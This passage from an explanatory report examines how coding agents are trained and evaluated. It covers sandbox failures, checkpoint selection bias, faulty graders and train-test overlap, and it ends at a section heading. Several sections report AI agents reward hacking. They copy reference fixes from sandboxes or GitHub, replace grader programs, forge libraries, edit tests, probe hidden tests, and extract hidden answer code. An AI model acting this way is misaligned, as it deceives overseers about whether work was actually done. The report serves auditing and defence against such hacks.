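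Those conditions can include crowded machines. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, because they spend most of their time waiting for the model. DeepSeek therefore puts as many as 3,200 containers on one machine. Neighbouring sandboxes slow one another down when they are busy at once. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, competition within processor cores increased delays for time-sensitive tasks by 45.2%, and better scheduling reduced that increase to 17.3%. Crowding can thus make a task with a strict time limit harder, even if neither the task nor the model changes.

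Some sandboxes fail outright. If 1% did, a job with 32,000 sandboxes would lose 320 attempts. Trainers usually discard the failed attempts. Senghaas and colleagues mask the model's output after a sandbox failure, so the optimiser ignores it. Chang and colleagues label a rollout "ABORTED" if the sandbox doesn't start, the grader times out or the connection drops, and remove the rollout from its group before computing advantages.

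Suppose the agent attempts the kernS task eight times, with three successes, four ordinary failures and one sandbox crash. If the crash stays in the group with a reward of 0, the mean reward is 0.375 and each success gets an advantage of +1.29. Without the crash, the mean is 0.429 and each success gets +1.15. An evaluator using the same rollouts would report 37.5% or 42.9%, depending on whether the crash counts. Another option is to retry the crashed attempt, as Chang and colleagues did on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, when a tool error spoiled an attempt.

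Dropping or retrying failed attempts is fair only if the agent didn't cause the failure. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a recursive text search from the root of the file system, which read a special kernel file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. If a trainer masks that rollout, the model gets no signal to avoid the command. In an evaluation, retrying the attempt would hide the behaviour, and counting it as a failure would lower the score. Long attempts also have more time to hit an infrastructure fault, so dropping failed attempts may leave a sample with too many short attempts and easy tasks.

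### Different limits and settings

Developers sometimes give an agent different limits in training and in the final test. Chang and colleagues did so for a web-search agent:

| Setting | Training | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum tool calls | 100 | 200 |
| Search service | A cheaper internal one | A separate standard one |
| Judging model | Qwen3-32B | A stronger, independent model |

They chose the cheaper judge because it had to score 512 rollouts at every training step. Each choice is reasonable, but the training reward and the final score are different measurements, which matters when comparing them.

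Systems also differ in how they treat unfinished attempts. In their reasoning and coding stages, Chang and colleagues masked responses that reached the length limit from the loss. The search agent instead received a reward of −0.1 if it used up its budget without answering. In a test, an unfinished attempt normally counts as a failure. A model whose trainer masked unfinished attempts was not directly penalized for running too long, so it may do badly in a test with a tighter limit.

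Sampling settings can also differ between training and evaluation for good reasons. A trainer needs varied attempts at each task, because the optimiser learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. An evaluator may prefer less random settings, or the ones that customers will use.

Raoof and colleagues kept most settings constant while they developed their training data. They ran all their evaluations in isolated sandboxes with one harness, Terminus-2, and published standard errors. For the main comparison with other models, though, they tested each model in both Terminus-2 and its original harness and reported the higher score. This keeps an unfamiliar harness from lowering another model's score, but it also favours lucky results. If a model is equally good in both harnesses and the errors are independent, the higher score will be too high by about 0.56 standard errors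 on average.

The same checkpoint can get noticeably different scores on the same benchmark. Chang and colleagues report that one checkpoint scored 71.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, in one table and 73.4% in another. Their final model scored 90.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems during the training run and 88.3% in a later evaluation. A two-point gap between a score measured during training and a published one may therefore have nothing to do with what the model learned.

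### Exact tokens for the trainer

An evaluator can work from a transcript, but a trainer needs the model's exact tokens and their log-probabilities. In the earlier example, a program split the saved text "kernS" into "k", "ern" and "S" instead of the model's "kern" and "S". Engineers call this mismatch retokenization drift.

The agent's edit and its test result are the same either way, so an evaluation wouldn't reveal the mistake, but in training it can distort the update. After a success, the optimiser raises log p, where p is a token's probability. The slope of log p with respect to the token's logit, the raw score that p is computed from, is 1 − p. If the model gave "kern" a probability of 0.5 and "k" a probability of 0.001, the slopes are 0.5 and 0.999, so the optimiser would push about twice as hard towards a way of splitting the word that the model almost never uses. The trainer would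 also have no recorded probability for "k" to compare with the current one.

Chang and colleagues describe two errors. Before each turn, many systems rebuild the conversation with a chat template, the pattern of markers that separates one speaker's text from another's. Reapplying the template can silently change earlier turns. A harness may also repair a malformed tool call, so that the model is trained on a call it didn't write. Their system avoids both errors by recording each turn's tokens as the model produces them and never rebuilding them from text. It uses the transcript only for inspection and evaluation.

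That approach requires control of the program that runs the agent. Commercial harnesses exchange text and tool calls with a model service and don't normally keep the tokens. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, solve this with a proxy between the harness and the model, similar in purpose to the interception server in verifiers. They change the harness's ordinary settings so that it sends its requests to the proxy, and leave its code alone. The proxy then handles each request in four steps:

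1. It identifies the format of the request, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.
2. It converts the request to a common format and asks for log-probabilities.
3. It forwards the request to the inference server and stores the prompt's token IDs, the response's token IDs and the log-probabilities.
4. It converts the response back to the format the harness expects and returns it.

The harness receives a normal reply, although the timing may differ. When a harness expects text to arrive bit by bit, Polar waits for the full response and then sends it as a simulated stream.

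Each request normally repeats the conversation so far, so a session produces many overlapping records. Polar joins two records if the later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the earlier one. It takes the model's tokens from the stored responses, and it takes the text between them, such as tool output, from the later prompt. A mask marks the model's tokens so the trainer learns only from those. If the harness replaces the conversation with a summary or starts a second agent, the beginnings no longer match and Polar starts a new record.

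Joining the records cut the number of updates over three training steps from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 minutes to 35.2. Xu and colleagues also tried treating each request as a separate training sample and giving it the whole session's reward. They saw significant reward hacking, which they attribute to noisy credit assignment.

Polar can keep part of a rollout after the harness times out, so training may still use an attempt that an evaluation would count as failed. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Polar scored the final code change in a fresh sandbox rather than the agent's own. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, also describes matching an agent's actions to token-level records so that different harnesses can share one training method.

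### Choosing the best checkpoint

A run with regular online evaluations produces a series of scored checkpoints, and the natural choice for release is the one with the highest score. That score will tend to overstate the checkpoint's performance, even if none of the test tasks were in the training data.

Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks. If a model has a true pass rate p of 50% and attempts each of the n tasks once, the standard error is:

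√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.25 / 89) ≈ 5.3 percentage points

Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints, all with a true pass rate of 50%. If the errors in their scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest score will be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate on average. The top checkpoint would appear to solve about 60% of the tasks, 10 points above its true rate. With 500 tasks, the standard error would be about 2.2 points and the top score about 4.2 points too high.

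In practice the errors aren't independent, because every checkpoint attempts the same tasks. Suppose every checkpoint always solves a quarter of the tasks, never solves another quarter and has an even chance on the rest. The average is still 50%, but only half the tasks can make their scores differ. With 89 tasks, the random variation between scores falls from 5.3 points to 3.7, and the winner's expected excess falls from 10 points to 7.

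Repeated attempts reduce this variation further:

| Test | Excess of the best of 20, if every task has an even chance | Excess of the best of 20, if only half do |
|---|---|---|
| 89 tasks, one attempt each | 9.9 points | 7.0 points |
| 89 tasks, three attempts each | 5.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 500 tasks, one attempt each | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 tasks, three attempts each | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |

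More attempts give a better estimate of how well a checkpoint does on these particular tasks, but they don't show whether the tasks represent terminal work in general. The best model in Raoof and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments scored 13.5% on Terminal-Bench 2 over three attempts per task, with a published standard error of 1.5 points. The formula above gives 2.1 points for 267 independent attempts. We would expect the smaller figure if the published error covers only variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. Such an error is useful for comparing models on this benchmark, but it understates the uncertainty about how they would do on other terminal tasks.

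Real checkpoints also differ in which tasks they solve. Two may be equally good overall, but one happens to do better on these 89 tasks. Choosing the higher score favours that checkpoint, and more attempts at the same tasks will only confirm its advantage.

The test can influence the released model in this way even though no gradient came from it. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints uses at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information from the test, which is far less than training on the tasks could convey but enough to produce the errors in the table. Developers also use the same tests for other decisions. Raoof and colleagues used their three suites to compare 95 ways of generating training tasks. Chang and colleagues used questions kept out of training to compare two versions of their search agent's training that differed in one setting. One version led at every matched evaluation, which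 is better evidence than a single high score, although every evaluation used the same questions.

Rerunning the chosen checkpoint on the same tasks would remove the luck in its original score, but only new tasks can show whether it was simply well suited to the first set. Raoof and colleagues based their development decisions on three benchmarks and measured five others only after the data experiments were complete. Their 32-billion-parameter model beat its closest open-data rival on four of the five. On the fifth, a test with medical records called MedAgentBench, it trailed by about 15 points, a weakness that the three development benchmarks alone could not have shown.

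Their smaller reinforcement-learning model may show the effect of selection. It had the best average of eight models, each trained on different data, and scored 35.7% on the 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified that they used to compare the models. It scored 31.9% on the full benchmark. We would expect a drop after selection, but the sample may also have been slightly easier.

Changing the grader doesn't make a final test independent if the same tasks were used to choose the checkpoint. During the last stage of Rufus-Air's training, Chang and colleagues checked a reward model's scores on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, every five steps. They released the checkpoint from step 29 and reported its win rate on the same benchmark, with another model as the grader. If the earlier scores influenced the choice of step 29, the win rate isn't an independent check of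 that choice.

Prime Intellect offers a version of SWE-bench Verified for quick online evaluation, with 468 of the 500 tasks. If 20 checkpoints each had a true pass rate of 50%, with one attempt per task and independent errors, the best score among them would still be about 4.3 points too high on average. The 32 omitted tasks are the slowest, not a random sample, so a model's pass rate on them may differ from its pass rate on the quick set. A model that solves 60% of the quick set could score anywhere from 56% to 63% on all 500 tasks.

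The full benchmark shares 94% of its tasks with the quick version, so it isn't a fresh test for a checkpoint that developers chose with the quick version. For an independent result, they would need tasks they had used neither to train the model nor to choose the checkpoint.

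## What audits of tasks and graders have found

New tasks keep memorised answers out of a test, but they don't fix a faulty grader. A grader produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong solution and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. Either error distorts the test score and, if training uses the same grader, also changes what the model learns.

Suppose an agent attempts one task eight times. One attempt solves it, one passes the grader without solving it, and six fail. The measured success rate is 25%, but the true rate is 12.5%. In training, GRPO gives both passing attempts an advantage of about +1.73, so it reinforces the false solution as strongly as the real one. With a correct grader, the real solution would have received about +2.65 and the false one about −0.38.

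Using the same faulty grader for training and evaluation also hides the fault's effect on the agent. Suppose that after more training the agent fools the grader in six of eight attempts and still solves the task in only one. Its score on the shared grader is 87.5%, which looks like excellent progress. On a grader without that fault, it would score 12.5%, the same as before.

False negatives lower the measured pass rate. If two of eight attempts solve the task but the grader passes only one, the rate is 12.5% instead of 25%. In training, the rejected solution gets an advantage of −0.38 instead of +1.73, so the optimiser makes a correct fix less likely.

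### Checking a grader with two known answers

Prime Intellect filtered several of its coding tasksets with its validate check, which requires the original project's fix (the reference fix) to pass and an untouched repository to fail. The company retried failures up to ten times to separate unreliable tasks from broken ones, then dropped the tasks that still failed.

| Taskset | Tasks before | Tasks left | Share left |
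|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 98.8% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 97.5% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85.2% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47.5% |

The shares are not directly comparable because the procedure varied. Multi-SWE's tasks had to pass twice with the reference fix, and a further filter removed tasks that an agent could pass without editing anything. Most of the 56 tasks dropped from R2E-Gym had tests that depended on timing or a network connection, so some might work on another machine. Prime Intellect published the dropped tasks, so anyone can check them.

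Retrying also lets some bad tasks through. If one pass in ten tries is enough, a task whose tests accept the reference fix only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of being kept. In training, its tests would reject a correct solution 70% of the time. Prime Intellect ran independent second passes to catch such tasks.

A larger problem is that validation tries only the reference fix and an empty submission, while agents submit many other things. Tests that come with a code change often check details of that change, such as the wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. An agent that fixes the bug without matching those details fails. The reference fix passes because its developers wrote the tests to go with it. Prime Intellect says its validation cannot catch this fault "by construction". The validation also misses any wrong fix that passes the tests, except an empty submission.

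One task in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, had a hidden test that contradicted its instruction. The task was to write code that lists the applications on a Mac, using the folder name for any application whose name the code couldn't read. Two agent setups did so and returned "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference fix removes the ".app" ending, which the instruction didn't mention. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) corrected the instruction in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, and five systems then solved the task, which none had solved before.

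### Repeated audits of SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, which introduced the benchmark of the same name, stated that people had verified every task and added enough context to make it solvable. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

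OpenAI began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigating agents then worked through each flagged task in its repository several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five experienced engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

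Some tests required details that the instruction left out, and some instructions were misleading. Other tests covered so little of the requested change that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for 4.1%, so the agents may be worse at noticing what a test doesn't check.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. OpenAI chose the reviewers, and its announcement mentions no independent check of their labels. The company also has an interest in the result because its models compete on the benchmark.

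Models can pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports that frontier models reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes, but a model could also have guessed an unstated detail or found the answer somewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

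In October, Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, published a repaired version. They had changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks:

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The grading setup or container decides the score | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
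| The instruction gives away the tests or the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

That is 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. However, the only specific change to 223 of the repaired tasks was in their grading files, for example to run fewer irrelevant tests. Without the first and last rows, 212 tasks remain, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's figure, although the two teams sorted faults differently.

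Dan and colleagues checked each repaired instruction by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, write the code from the instruction alone. They released the repair only if that code passed the hidden tests. This can expose a false negative that the reference fix never would, but it is slow, as the review took 23 engineers 404 hours.

### Wrong fixes that pass

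Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked whether tests would accept wrong solutions, which an engineer can't establish by writing a correct one. He had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks from the repaired SWE-bench Pro, and on 23 of them it produced a wrong patch that passed. One patch was little more than a table of the tests' inputs. For each of the 23, Rajan obtained an extra test that the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails. Another 35 tasks had passing patches that he couldn't determine to be right or wrong.

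The result of such an audit depends on the attacker. Rajan looked for patches that passed but differed from the reference fix on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and found one for 22.4% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and 57.8% with the newer Sonnet 5.5. Both models saw the start of the reference fix so they could avoid copying it. An agent in training wouldn't have that help, and without it Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. But a training run makes far more attempts than Rajan did.

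A patch that behaves differently can still be right if it handles some unusual input in another reasonable way. If only the cases described in the bug report count, Sonnet 5.5's rate falls from 57.8% to 21.8%, or from 32.0% to 10.2% without the reference fix. Rajan also corrected his first figure of 28.6%, because on three of the 14 tasks it counted, the supposed exploit was the reference fix itself.

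Attacks show what a grader would accept, but a model trying to solve the task may rarely submit such a patch, so Rajan also examined public training data. The SWE-smith project had released 5,016 agent attempts that had passed their tests and that its developers had used to fine-tune an open coding model. Rajan ran 873 of them alongside the reference fixes. In 19.4%, the agent's patch gave a different result from the reference fix on a case in the bug report, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. In a sample of R2E-Gym's training attempts, 5.4% were judged to be wrong fixes. R2E-Gym had lost only 1.2% of its tasks in Prime Intellect's validation, so a taskset can do very well on that check and still reward wrong code.

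These rates are uncertain because models made every final judgement about the training data. A second reviewing model called more of the SWE-smith patches wrong, and the rate that either reviewer supports is 10.5%. Rajan confirmed 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) on the public leaderboard of another benchmark, DeepSWE. His rule was strict and probably misses some. He cites a different audit, TestJack, that rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. These estimates are too far apart to establish how often leaderboard passes are wrong.

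Weak graders are hard to fix. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the reference fix. Adding those 65 would have replaced false positives with false negatives. In one run, a model judging whether the new tests worked rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was.

One kind of audit can miss faults that another finds. Rajan's attacks and a longer attempt by an agent revealed no faults in four graders for scientific tasks. But when he then damaged the reference outputs in known ways, such as by scaling the numbers, the same graders accepted some of the damaged results. A stronger agent can also reveal faults that no earlier agent reached. Dan and colleagues found 39 faulty tasks only after capable agents had written reasonable solutions that the tests rejected.

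The audits also cover mostly public coding tasks, and some of the largest came from companies that publish the tasks. Little comparable evidence exists for the private environments that laboratories buy. Barber and Denain's interviewees called resistance to reward hacking the most important mark of quality in an environment, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations". That suggests private graders start out with many faults, but outsiders can't tell how many remain.

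### Hiding the grading files or moving the grader

Good tests don't help if the agent can read the answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that, during both training and evaluation, recovered reference code left in the sandbox or in the repository's history. In one early training run, this happened in 12.33% of the attempts on a coding taskset called CodeWorld and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward, so training reinforced copying. These figures imply that at most about 16% of all attempts earned a reward without recovering the reference code. The developers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files.

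Even when the grading files are withheld until scoring, as in Prime Intellect's tasksets, the grader still depends on programs that the agent may have changed. Dan and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Pro with a scripted agent, which received full marks by replacing a program that the grader used, without editing any source code.

Their new version grades the agent's work in a separate sandbox. It saves the agent's changes to the repository as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the task and runs the tests there. Programs and caches that the agent altered outside the patch aren't carried over. In their runs, several models that couldn't download a software library made a fake one, which the patch didn't include. All of these attempts passed in the agent's own sandbox and failed in the fresh one.

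| What the agent does | Grading files withheld until scoring | Grading in a separate sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the tests during the attempt | Blocked | Blocked only if the files are also missing from the agent's sandbox |
| Changes programs or caches that the grader uses | Possible | Blocked |
| Includes a forged library in the patch | Possible | Possible |
| Copies the fix from the web | Possible | Possible |
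| Writes code that works only for the tested cases | Possible | Possible |

The problems in the last three rows need other defences. Dan and colleagues inspect patches for forged libraries and block all network access during the attempt, except to the model. They adopted this restriction after a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, only 237 of those solutions held up. Only better tests can deal with code that works just for the tested cases, because that code is part of the patch that moves to the new sandbox.

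Separate grading can help honest agents too. When Dan and colleagues ran three open models in several harnesses and graded them in the agents' own sandboxes, the grader crashed in 13 attempts because the agent had rebuilt a component with a different version of a program. But a patch doesn't contain everything. If the task is to configure a server or leave a program running, the grader needs the whole machine, including anything the agent tampered with, so terminal tasks are harder to grade separately than bug fixes.

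### Three scores for one model

An evaluator who catches every false solution still has to decide how to count them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, faced this decision in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

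METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

The choices open to METR are the same ones a trainer has in the example of eight attempts, with one real solution and one false one:

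| How to count a detected cheat | Test score in the example | Advantage of the false solution | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a success | 25% | +1.73 | over 270 hours |
| As a failure | 12.5% | −0.38 | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave it out | 14.3% | none | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for measuring what a model will do honestly, but it may understate ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it. Excluding cheating attempts instead removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Under either rule, undetected cheating still counts as success.

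METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the legal right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Barber and Denain had written that models became less prone to hacking over the previous year. METR's result doesn't necessarily contradict that, because it concerns one model, and METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. But the result does show that a new release won't necessarily cheat less than earlier models.

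### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Detecting a hack usually requires someone to read the attempt and judge it. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini released in October 2025, avoids this by taking existing coding tasks and changing the tests to contradict the instruction. An honest agent should fail or report the conflict, so the pass rate directly measures hacking. *Truthgate* (2026) reports that frontier models often passed, especially on tasks from SWE-bench, by changing the tests or writing special cases for them.

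Such rates don't carry over to ordinary tasks. On an impossible task, an agent has no honest way to succeed, and some agents may treat the tests as the more reliable statement of what the user wants. EvilGenie, another 2025 benchmark, detects hacks by running hidden tests, monitoring the test files and inspecting the code. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises EvilGenie's results as showing that hacking was more common on ambiguous tasks with defective checks or wrong expected answers. Faulty tasks may therefore cause hacks as well as fail to detect them. If so, the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro matter even when they only make a task too strict.

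*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a way to find contradictory tasks before any agent attempts them. One model reads the instruction and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification of the intended behaviour in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. If the specification contradicts a formal version of the tests, Lean produces a proof of the conflict. The proof depends on the specification being correct, and the model may have misread an ambiguous instruction.

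Solvable tasks can also reveal reward hacking if some tests stay hidden. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents visible tests for each feature of a program and hid tests that combine the features. Every frontier agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but it must also include ordinary bugs, because an honest programmer can get two features right and still fail to make them work together.

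### Whether habits from training recur in tests

GRPO's arithmetic implies that a flawed grader will reinforce false solutions. How much this changes a model in practice is less clear, and two experiments from 2026 produced differing results.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems under two conditions, using the same tasks and random seeds in both. The reward came from the problems' original tests, about three per task, in one condition and from about a hundred stronger tests per task in the other. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance and repeated the design with two more small models.

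The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang's audit judged about 48% of the falsely rewarded programs to be actually wrong; the rest had failed the stronger tests for other reasons. But on problems kept out of training, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and the data rule out a difference of much more than 0.75 points. The share of false passes didn't grow during training. Untrained models already made the same mistakes, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to exploit the tests.

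Zhang could also predict which tasks would give false rewards. Before training, he drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. The count correlated at 0.80 with the false rewards during training. A developer could run this check with little compute on any taskset that has a second, stronger set of tests.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, got a very different result. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as an agent in coding environments with exploitable graders, then tested it on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks were not in its training. Its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on the version based on short programming problems, but only slightly on the version based on SWE-bench. These figures compare the model before and after training, so some of the increase may come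 from coding RL in general. But a rise of 35 points on new tasks is good evidence that hacking learned in training can carry over to a test.

The experiments' results may differ because the faults were of different kinds. In Zhang's largest group of false passes, all 55 wrong programs were distinct and none looked like a deliberate trick. A mistake that happens to pass one task's tests doesn't help on the next, so GRPO has little shared behavior to reinforce. An agent that can edit files and run commands may find an exploit that works on many tasks, and each success then reinforces it. Zhang also used much smaller models, only 400 training steps, and problems that a model answers in a single response. His result suggests that scattered gaps in tests are less of a concern, but it is weak evidence about a sandbox where the same exploit works on every task.

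Before RL with the exploitable graders, Khursheed and colleagues trained some copies of the model to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. After RL, these copies also hacked the impossible coding tasks, even when the team kept rewarding them for following the rules. They hacked less than the original model on simple text tasks unlike the training environments, so a developer who tested them only on such tasks would have underestimated how often they hacked in code.

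## What audits of overlap between training and test material have found

Contamination is a model's exposure to evaluation material, in training or during the test, that makes its score misleading even if the grader is sound. In the simplest case, the model trained on the test question and its answer. With agents, the exposure is often partial, as when the instruction is new but the agent has already used the repository, database or tools thousands of times.

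### From the same task to the same rules

| What training and test share | Example | What the agent may already know |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | The kernS bug in both sets | The fix |
| The same repository at another commit | Another SymPy bug, from a different date | The layout of the code, how to run its tests and sometimes the fix |
| The same simulated application with new instructions | Two errands in one online shop | Where the data is and which steps the shop's rules allow |
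| The same tool descriptions | Two shops with different stock but the same ordering tools | Which tool does what and which inputs it rejects |
| The same grading rules | Unrelated tasks, all scored by the final state of a database | What earns a point and what nobody checks |

A training task can reveal the answer to an older test task from the same repository if it starts from code that already contains the fix. A training task from before the fix can't. For example, after SymPy's developers fixed the function kernS, the corrected version stayed in the code. An agent training on a later version of SymPy may read that function while working on something else, and so see the answer to the test task.

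Overlap in the lower rows doesn't always spoil a test. An agent built for one company's shop will use that shop's database and tools every day, so its test should use them too. But the same test would overstate how well the agent handles a shop it has never seen.

### No matching words, one familiar shop

A common way to look for overlap is to compare text. An n-gram is a sequence of N consecutive words. If G(test) is the set of different n-grams in the test set and G(train) is the same for the training set, the overlap rate is:

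overlap = |G(test) ∩ G(train)| / |G(test)|

N-gram overlap is the share of the test set's word sequences of length N that also occur in the training set. A small N counts everyday phrases as overlap, and a large N misses reworded text.

In one simulated shop, a training instruction might be "A customer wants to return the blue kettle from order 4417. Refund the original card." A test instruction might be "Change the delivery address on order 9032 to 18 Mill Lane, then email the buyer." With N = 5, the test instruction contains 11 sequences. The two instructions have no two neighbouring words in common, so none of these sequences occurs in the training instruction and the overlap is zero.

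But both tasks use the same database and tools. An agent that has practised returns has already learned most of what the address change requires: how to look up an order, what the status codes mean and which changes the shop forbids after dispatch.

The result also depends on which text is compared. Suppose the harness puts the same 600 words of tool descriptions before every training and test instruction. A 15-word test instruction then becomes a 615-word prompt with 611 five-word sequences. If no sequence repeats, 596 of them lie entirely within the tool descriptions, so the overlap rises from zero to 97.5%. Neither figure measures how much easier training has made the test.

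An average overlap rate can also hide real copies. If 5 of 500 equally long test tasks are word-for-word copies of training tasks and the rest share nothing, the overall rate is only 1%, but a rate for each task would reveal the copies. With code, high overlap can be a false alarm. Two versions of SymPy a week apart share nearly all their text, even if the bug in the later one is new.

### What the usual safeguards miss

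| Safeguard | What it catches or prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate search | Copied or lightly edited tasks | New tasks in a familiar environment |
| Canary strings | Training on files that still contain the string | Copies without the string |
| Tasks newer than the model | Memorised answers | Familiarity with the repository, and answers the agent finds online |
| Private test sets | Training on public copies of the test | Overlap with public environments |
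| Splits by environment family | Practice with the same database and tools | Shared harnesses and graders, and whatever the base model already knew |

Near-duplicate search compares each training item with each test item. It can use n-grams, or it can use numerical representations of meaning, which also catch some paraphrases. Either way it needs a similarity threshold, and a strict one will discard legitimate tasks that are only about the same subject.

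Canary strings, the unique codes in some benchmark files, help keep those files out of training data only if the developer searches for the codes. An evaluator can also ask a model to complete the code. A model that succeeds has very probably trained on the file or a copy of it. Failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't, since a model can learn from a file without memorising a random string in it.

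A task written after a developer collected its last training data can't have been in that data. This assurance doesn't extend to the next model, so some benchmarks keep updating their tasks. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) cites LiveBench and LiveCodeBench as examples. Evaluators also need the right date, because a published cut-off may cover only the text from the first stage of training, and the developer may have kept adding RL tasks for months afterward.

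Keeping a test private prevents accidental copying, but anyone who tests a model through its developer's online service sends the developer the prompts. The tester must then rely on a contract or on trust to keep the tasks out of training. Privacy also makes a test's faults harder to find. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because it could read the 731 public tasks, but outsiders can't read the tasks in a private set.

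### Keeping whole environments apart

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to recover from tool errors. They built 557 simulated services, such as hotel booking and literature search, each with its own database, tools and 60 tasks. Because tasks within an environment share a database and a set of tools, the team split training and test material by environment family, which puts all 60 of a service's tasks on the same side. If a developer instead held out a random tenth of the 33,420 tasks, almost every test task would come from a service that also supplied about 54 training tasks.

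Because their final tests were public benchmarks, they also searched their generated text for near-duplicates of the benchmarks' instructions and tool descriptions. They kept the benchmarks' reference answers out of the prompts of every model that helped produce training data. But they don't publish the similarity threshold or the number of matches, so readers can't tell how strict the search was.

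Dong and colleagues' training method assumes that experience in one task helps with others in the same environment. They extracted 1,170 recovery rules by comparing successful and failed rollouts. One rule for a table-editing service, for example, is to identify the right table before the record and to reread the record after changing it. In the RL stage, they used 2,500 tasks from another project, EnvScaler, and looked up the rules by environment, so a rule learned from one task guided training on another. If such rules help, a new task is easier in a familiar environment than in an unfamiliar one, but they didn't measure how much easier.

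It isn't always obvious which benchmarks belong to the same family. To find realistic errors, one research team ran agents on nine public benchmarks and collected 24,510 error messages. One of the nine was τ³-Bench, the newer version of τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark on which the team later tested its model. The team trained on no τ³-Bench tasks and took only general types of error from the nine, such as timeouts and missing permissions. Its model beat the rival Agent-World by 7.5 points on τ²-Bench and by 6.9 points on ToolSandbox, which was not among the nine. These similar margins give no sign that using τ³-Bench errors gave the model a special advantage on τ²-Bench, although two benchmarks can't rule one out. Under a strict rule, τ²-Bench and τ³-Bench would still count as one family.

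Splitting training and test material can't remove what a base model learned earlier. Dong and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B and didn't control what its developers had trained it on. All the trained models in their comparison used the same base, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the scores.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified at OpenAI

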